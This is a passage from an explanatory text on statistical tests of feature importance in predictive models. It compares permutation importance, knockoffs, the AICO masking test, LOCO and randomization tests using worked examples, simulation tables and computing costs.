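To compute permutation importance, a popular measure, the analyst shuffles the values of X_j across the test observations, without using the conditional distribution, and records how much the loss rises. Shuffling breaks the link between X_j and Y, but also the links between X_j and the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch's warning that the model then has to predict in regions with little or no training data.

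For example, suppose a small decision tree for the house predicts 15 kWh if the windows are shut. If they are open, it predicts 10 on mild days and 15 on cold or hot ones. These predictions are correct for every combination that occurs. But shuffling the windows turns a sixth of all days into mild days with shut windows, a combination that never occurs and for which the tree predicts 15 instead of 10. The mean squared error rises by 4.2, compared with 6.9 from shuffling the temperature. The windows therefore look more than half as important as the temperature, even though they are irrelevant.

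If she instead redraws the windows given the temperature, they stay open on every mild day. None of the tree's predictions change, so the windows have zero importance.

According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), there is no known fully valid test based on permutation importance, and a plain t-test on it rejects the null hypothesis too often, particularly when features are highly correlated. Retraining the model on the shuffled data, as Mandel and Barnett did, doesn't solve the problem.

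### Knockoffs

Knockoffs also use fake features, but they produce a list of selected features instead of a p-value for each. The analyst creates a fake copy of every feature without looking at Y. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. This is stricter than requiring only that one fake feature be drawn from its distribution given the other features.

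She then fits a model to the originals and copies together and computes a score W_j for each feature, such as the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient. A relevant feature should have a large positive score. An irrelevant one is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the sign of its score is a coin flip. The number of scores below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have scores above t. She selects every feature with a score of at least t, using the smallest t for which

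(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

If 20 scores are at or above t and one is at or below −t, for example, the ratio is 2/20, or 10 percent.

The knockoff procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected, at or below q. The size of a test is instead the probability that it wrongly identifies an irrelevant feature as relevant. Testing 1,000 irrelevant features at the 5 percent level therefore produces about 50 false positives, however few relevant features the tests find. With knockoffs at q = 5 percent, an average of up to 5 in 100 selected features may be irrelevant, so the number of mistakes can grow with the number of correct selections.

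### Masking a feature

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, avoid both refitting and fake features. (Horel and Giesecke also designed the test based on a network's average squared slope.) Their test works as follows:

1. Fit a model to training data.
2. For each test observation, replace X_j with a fixed reference value. For a continuous feature, this is its average in the training data. For a discrete one, it is the most common value other than the observation's own.
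3. Record how much the loss changes.
4. Count the observations for which the loss rises, and reject if there are too many.

The null hypothesis is that the median change in loss is zero or negative. If the median is exactly zero, the loss is equally likely to rise or fall on each observation, so the number of rises is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin flips. With 100 test observations, the analyst rejects if the loss rises for 59 or more. If it rises for exactly 58, she rejects with a probability of about a quarter, which makes the test's size exactly 5 percent. The test requires only that the changes are independent and have a continuous distribution with a single median.

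This guarantee applies to the fitted model and the chosen mask, not to the population. Suppose the analyst applies AICO to her linear regression for the house, which predicts 15 kWh with the windows shut and 11.67 with them open. Masking swaps these two predictions and raises the squared error on about 65 percent of days. With 200 test days, the test would almost always flag the windows. The model does use the windows to predict, but they are still irrelevant. The test would also usually miss the temperature, whose fitted coefficient is close to zero. AICO repeats the t-test's mistakes if the fitted model contains them, so the analyst has to start with a model that fits well.

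### What the median can hide

Even with a perfect model, AICO can miss a feature that affects the outcome for fewer than half of observations. Suppose X is uniform between −1 and 1, and raises the average outcome by 4 when it exceeds 0.5 but has no effect otherwise. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a decision tree has learned the step exactly. Masking replaces X with its average, 0, which leaves the tree's prediction unchanged for three quarters of the observations. The loss can therefore rise for at most a quarter of them, and the test will never reject. Masking still raises the mean squared error by 4, so a test of the average change would easily find the feature.

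With a neural network, AICO would probably detect X, because the network's predictions would vary slightly with X even where X has no effect. Masking X would therefore raise the loss by a tiny amount for about half of those observations. Together with the observations where X has a real effect, this would make the loss rise in about 62 percent of cases.

With a 0-or-1 outcome, the test can miss a feature that matters for everyone. Suppose three quarters of borrowers are renters, who default 30 percent of the time, and the rest are owners, who default 10 percent of the time. Masking whether a borrower rents gives each group the other's prediction. The loss then rises only for renters who default and owners who don't, who make up 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45 percent of borrowers. Because this is less than half, the median change is negative, and more data makes the test less likely to flag renting.

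Something similar may have happened in Giesecke and colleagues' analysis of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders. AICO flagged nine of 23 features as predictors of default: the repayment status in each of six months, marital status, sex and age. It flagged none of the six payment amounts, and masking them lowered the loss for most cardholders. If most people paid less than the average, masking made them look like better payers, which improves the prediction for anyone who did not default. The result is therefore weak evidence that the amounts are irrelevant.

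### A comparison on 19 features

To compare AICO with its rivals, Giesecke and colleagues generated data from

Y = 3 + 4X₁ + X₁X₂ + 3X₃² + 2X₄X₅ + 6X₆ + 2 sin(X₇) + exp(X₈) + 5X₉ + 3X₁₀ + 4X₁₁ + 5X₁₂ + noise

with a noise standard deviation of 1. Seven more features, X₁₃ to X₁₉, were irrelevant. X₁ and X₆ had a correlation of 0.85, as did the irrelevant X₁₅ and X₁₆. Each of ten runs used a million training observations and 500,000 test observations, and the main model was a neural network with 300 hidden units.

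The competitors included LOCO, the holdout randomization test and the conditional permutation test, which rearranges the observed values of X_j according to its distribution given the other features. They also included Gaussian knockoffs, which assume that the features are jointly normal, and deep knockoffs, which use a neural network to learn the features' distribution.

The table shows the results at the 5 percent level. The third column comes from a version of the experiment with a 0-or-1 outcome. The last column comes from 1,000 runs of the original version with only 10,000 training and 5,000 test observations.

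| Method | Irrelevant features flagged (of 70) | Relevant features missed (of 120) | Irrelevant flagged, 0-or-1 outcome (of 70) | Irrelevant flagged, smaller samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.7% |
| LOCO | 2 | 0 | 33 | 10.3% |
| Holdout randomization | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5.1% |
| Conditional permutation | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6.4% |
| Deep knockoffs | 8 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Gaussian knockoffs | 21 | 0 | 11 | – |

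AICO made the fewest mistakes in the original version, but the two randomization tests came closer to flagging 3 or 4 of the 70 irrelevant features, as a 5 percent test should. AICO usually flags fewer because using an irrelevant feature makes a model's predictions slightly worse. Masking the feature therefore tends to lower the loss, and the median change in loss is a little below zero.

The LOCO results fit the earlier calculation for two models of slightly different accuracy. Giesecke and colleagues suggest the same cause, that small discrepancies between the two separately trained networks do not cancel. These discrepancies may be larger with a 0-or-1 outcome because prediction is harder.

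The knockoff results have to be judged differently because there are too few features for the usual threshold. With q = 5 percent, the ratio in the formula can't fall to 5 percent unless at least 20 features are selected, and there are only 19. The comparison must have used a more lenient rule, most likely the common variant that leaves out the 1. With so few features, that variant selects every feature whose score is larger than the size of the most negative score. Ideal knockoffs would then select about one irrelevant feature per run, or ten in all. The deep knockoffs' 8 is consistent with this, but the Gaussian knockoffs' 21 is well above it, probably because several of the features were not normal. About 15 percent of the features selected by Gaussian knockoffs were irrelevant, compared with 6.5 percent for deep knockoffs.

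We can learn little about power from this experiment, because the network explained more than 99 percent of the variance of Y and all four tests found every relevant feature in every run, even in the smaller samples. The task was harder with a 0-or-1 outcome. When Giesecke and colleagues reduced the test set to 1,000 observations but kept a million for training, AICO missed 29 of 120 relevant features, including X₈ in all ten runs.

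The irrelevant features in the main design were also independent of the relevant ones, which makes them easy to recognize. In a separate check, Giesecke and colleagues made the irrelevant feature X₁₃ correlated with X₁. AICO remained accurate until the correlation was close to 1, when the network could no longer distinguish the two features.

Masking can create unrealistic combinations, just as shuffling does. Setting X₁₅ to its average while X₁₆ keeps an extreme value produces a point that is rare in the network's training data. In 2,000 further runs, the original version of AICO flagged X₁₅ and X₁₆ about 6 percent of the time, but the other irrelevant features at most 0.1 percent. Giesecke and colleagues then masked each continuous feature with its linear prediction from the others and averaged the three best of five networks. In another 2,000 runs, this version never flagged X₁₅ and flagged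 X₁₆ once.

### Computing costs

AICO's clearest advantage is speed. The next table shows what each method requires to test 100 features once the main model is trained.

| Method | Extra work for 100 features |
|---|---|
| LOCO | 100 refits, each without one feature |
| Conditional randomization, 1,000 draws | 100 conditional distributions and 100,000 refits |
| Holdout randomization, 1,000 draws | 100 conditional distributions and 100,000 sets of new predictions |
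| Knockoffs | one joint distribution and one fit with 200 columns |
| AICO | 100 sets of new predictions |

In the 19-feature experiment, AICO was more than 1,000 times faster than holdout randomization, the next fastest test. It was nearly 100 times faster than Gaussian knockoffs and four times faster than permutation importance. Refitting a model even once per feature may be infeasible if it takes days to train.

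### Small samples

Few analysts have a million observations. Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared several of these methods with 300 observations and 50 features, repeating each experiment 50 times. Their comparison included a competing method of their own but not AICO.

In their simulations, the split test of Williamson and colleagues had low power and rejected too often, since its guarantee holds only in large samples. Another fix for LOCO, which adds an artificial term to the standard error, made the test so conservative that it detected almost nothing. Holdout randomization kept the correct error rate but usually lost power because the model had less training data. With gradient boosting, a method that combines many small trees, setting aside test data lowered the model's R² from 0.91 to 0.89. When a neural network predicted almost equally well with and without the split, holdout randomization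 lost no power.

The distilled conditional randomization test avoids the split. It predicts Y from the other features once and then tests whether X_j explains what is left. It did well in the first design, where the relevant features formed a block. But it had little power in the second, where an irrelevant feature was a near-copy of the only relevant one, because predicting Y from the near-copy removed most of the signal.

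*LOCO-AdaMP* reports similar difficulties with 200 observations. Confidence intervals from LOCO with a single split often included zero for the weakest relevant feature, while intervals from two versions that combine many models fitted to small random subsets of the data often excluded zero. When that feature was strongly correlated with another, only the paper's own method detected it often.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues' own method, semi-knockoffs, also avoids the split. It creates two fake versions of X_j. The first adds a shuffled residual to a prediction of X_j from the other features. The second does the same, but its prediction also uses Y. If X_j is irrelevant, Y adds nothing to the prediction, so the two versions have the same distribution. The analyst tests whether the fitted model's losses differ between them. The proof of exact error rates assumes that she knows both prediction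 functions, and the argument for estimated ones rests partly on a conjecture. The method controlled false rejections in both designs and had the most power in the second.

But the true function was linear in both designs, so an ordinary t-test would have been valid too. When the function is nonlinear, semi-knockoffs can miss a relevant feature, just as the t-test can. If Y = X² plus noise and X is symmetric about zero, the average of X is zero at every value of Y, so knowing Y does not change the prediction of X. The two fake versions then have the same distribution, and the method misses X however much data the analyst collects.
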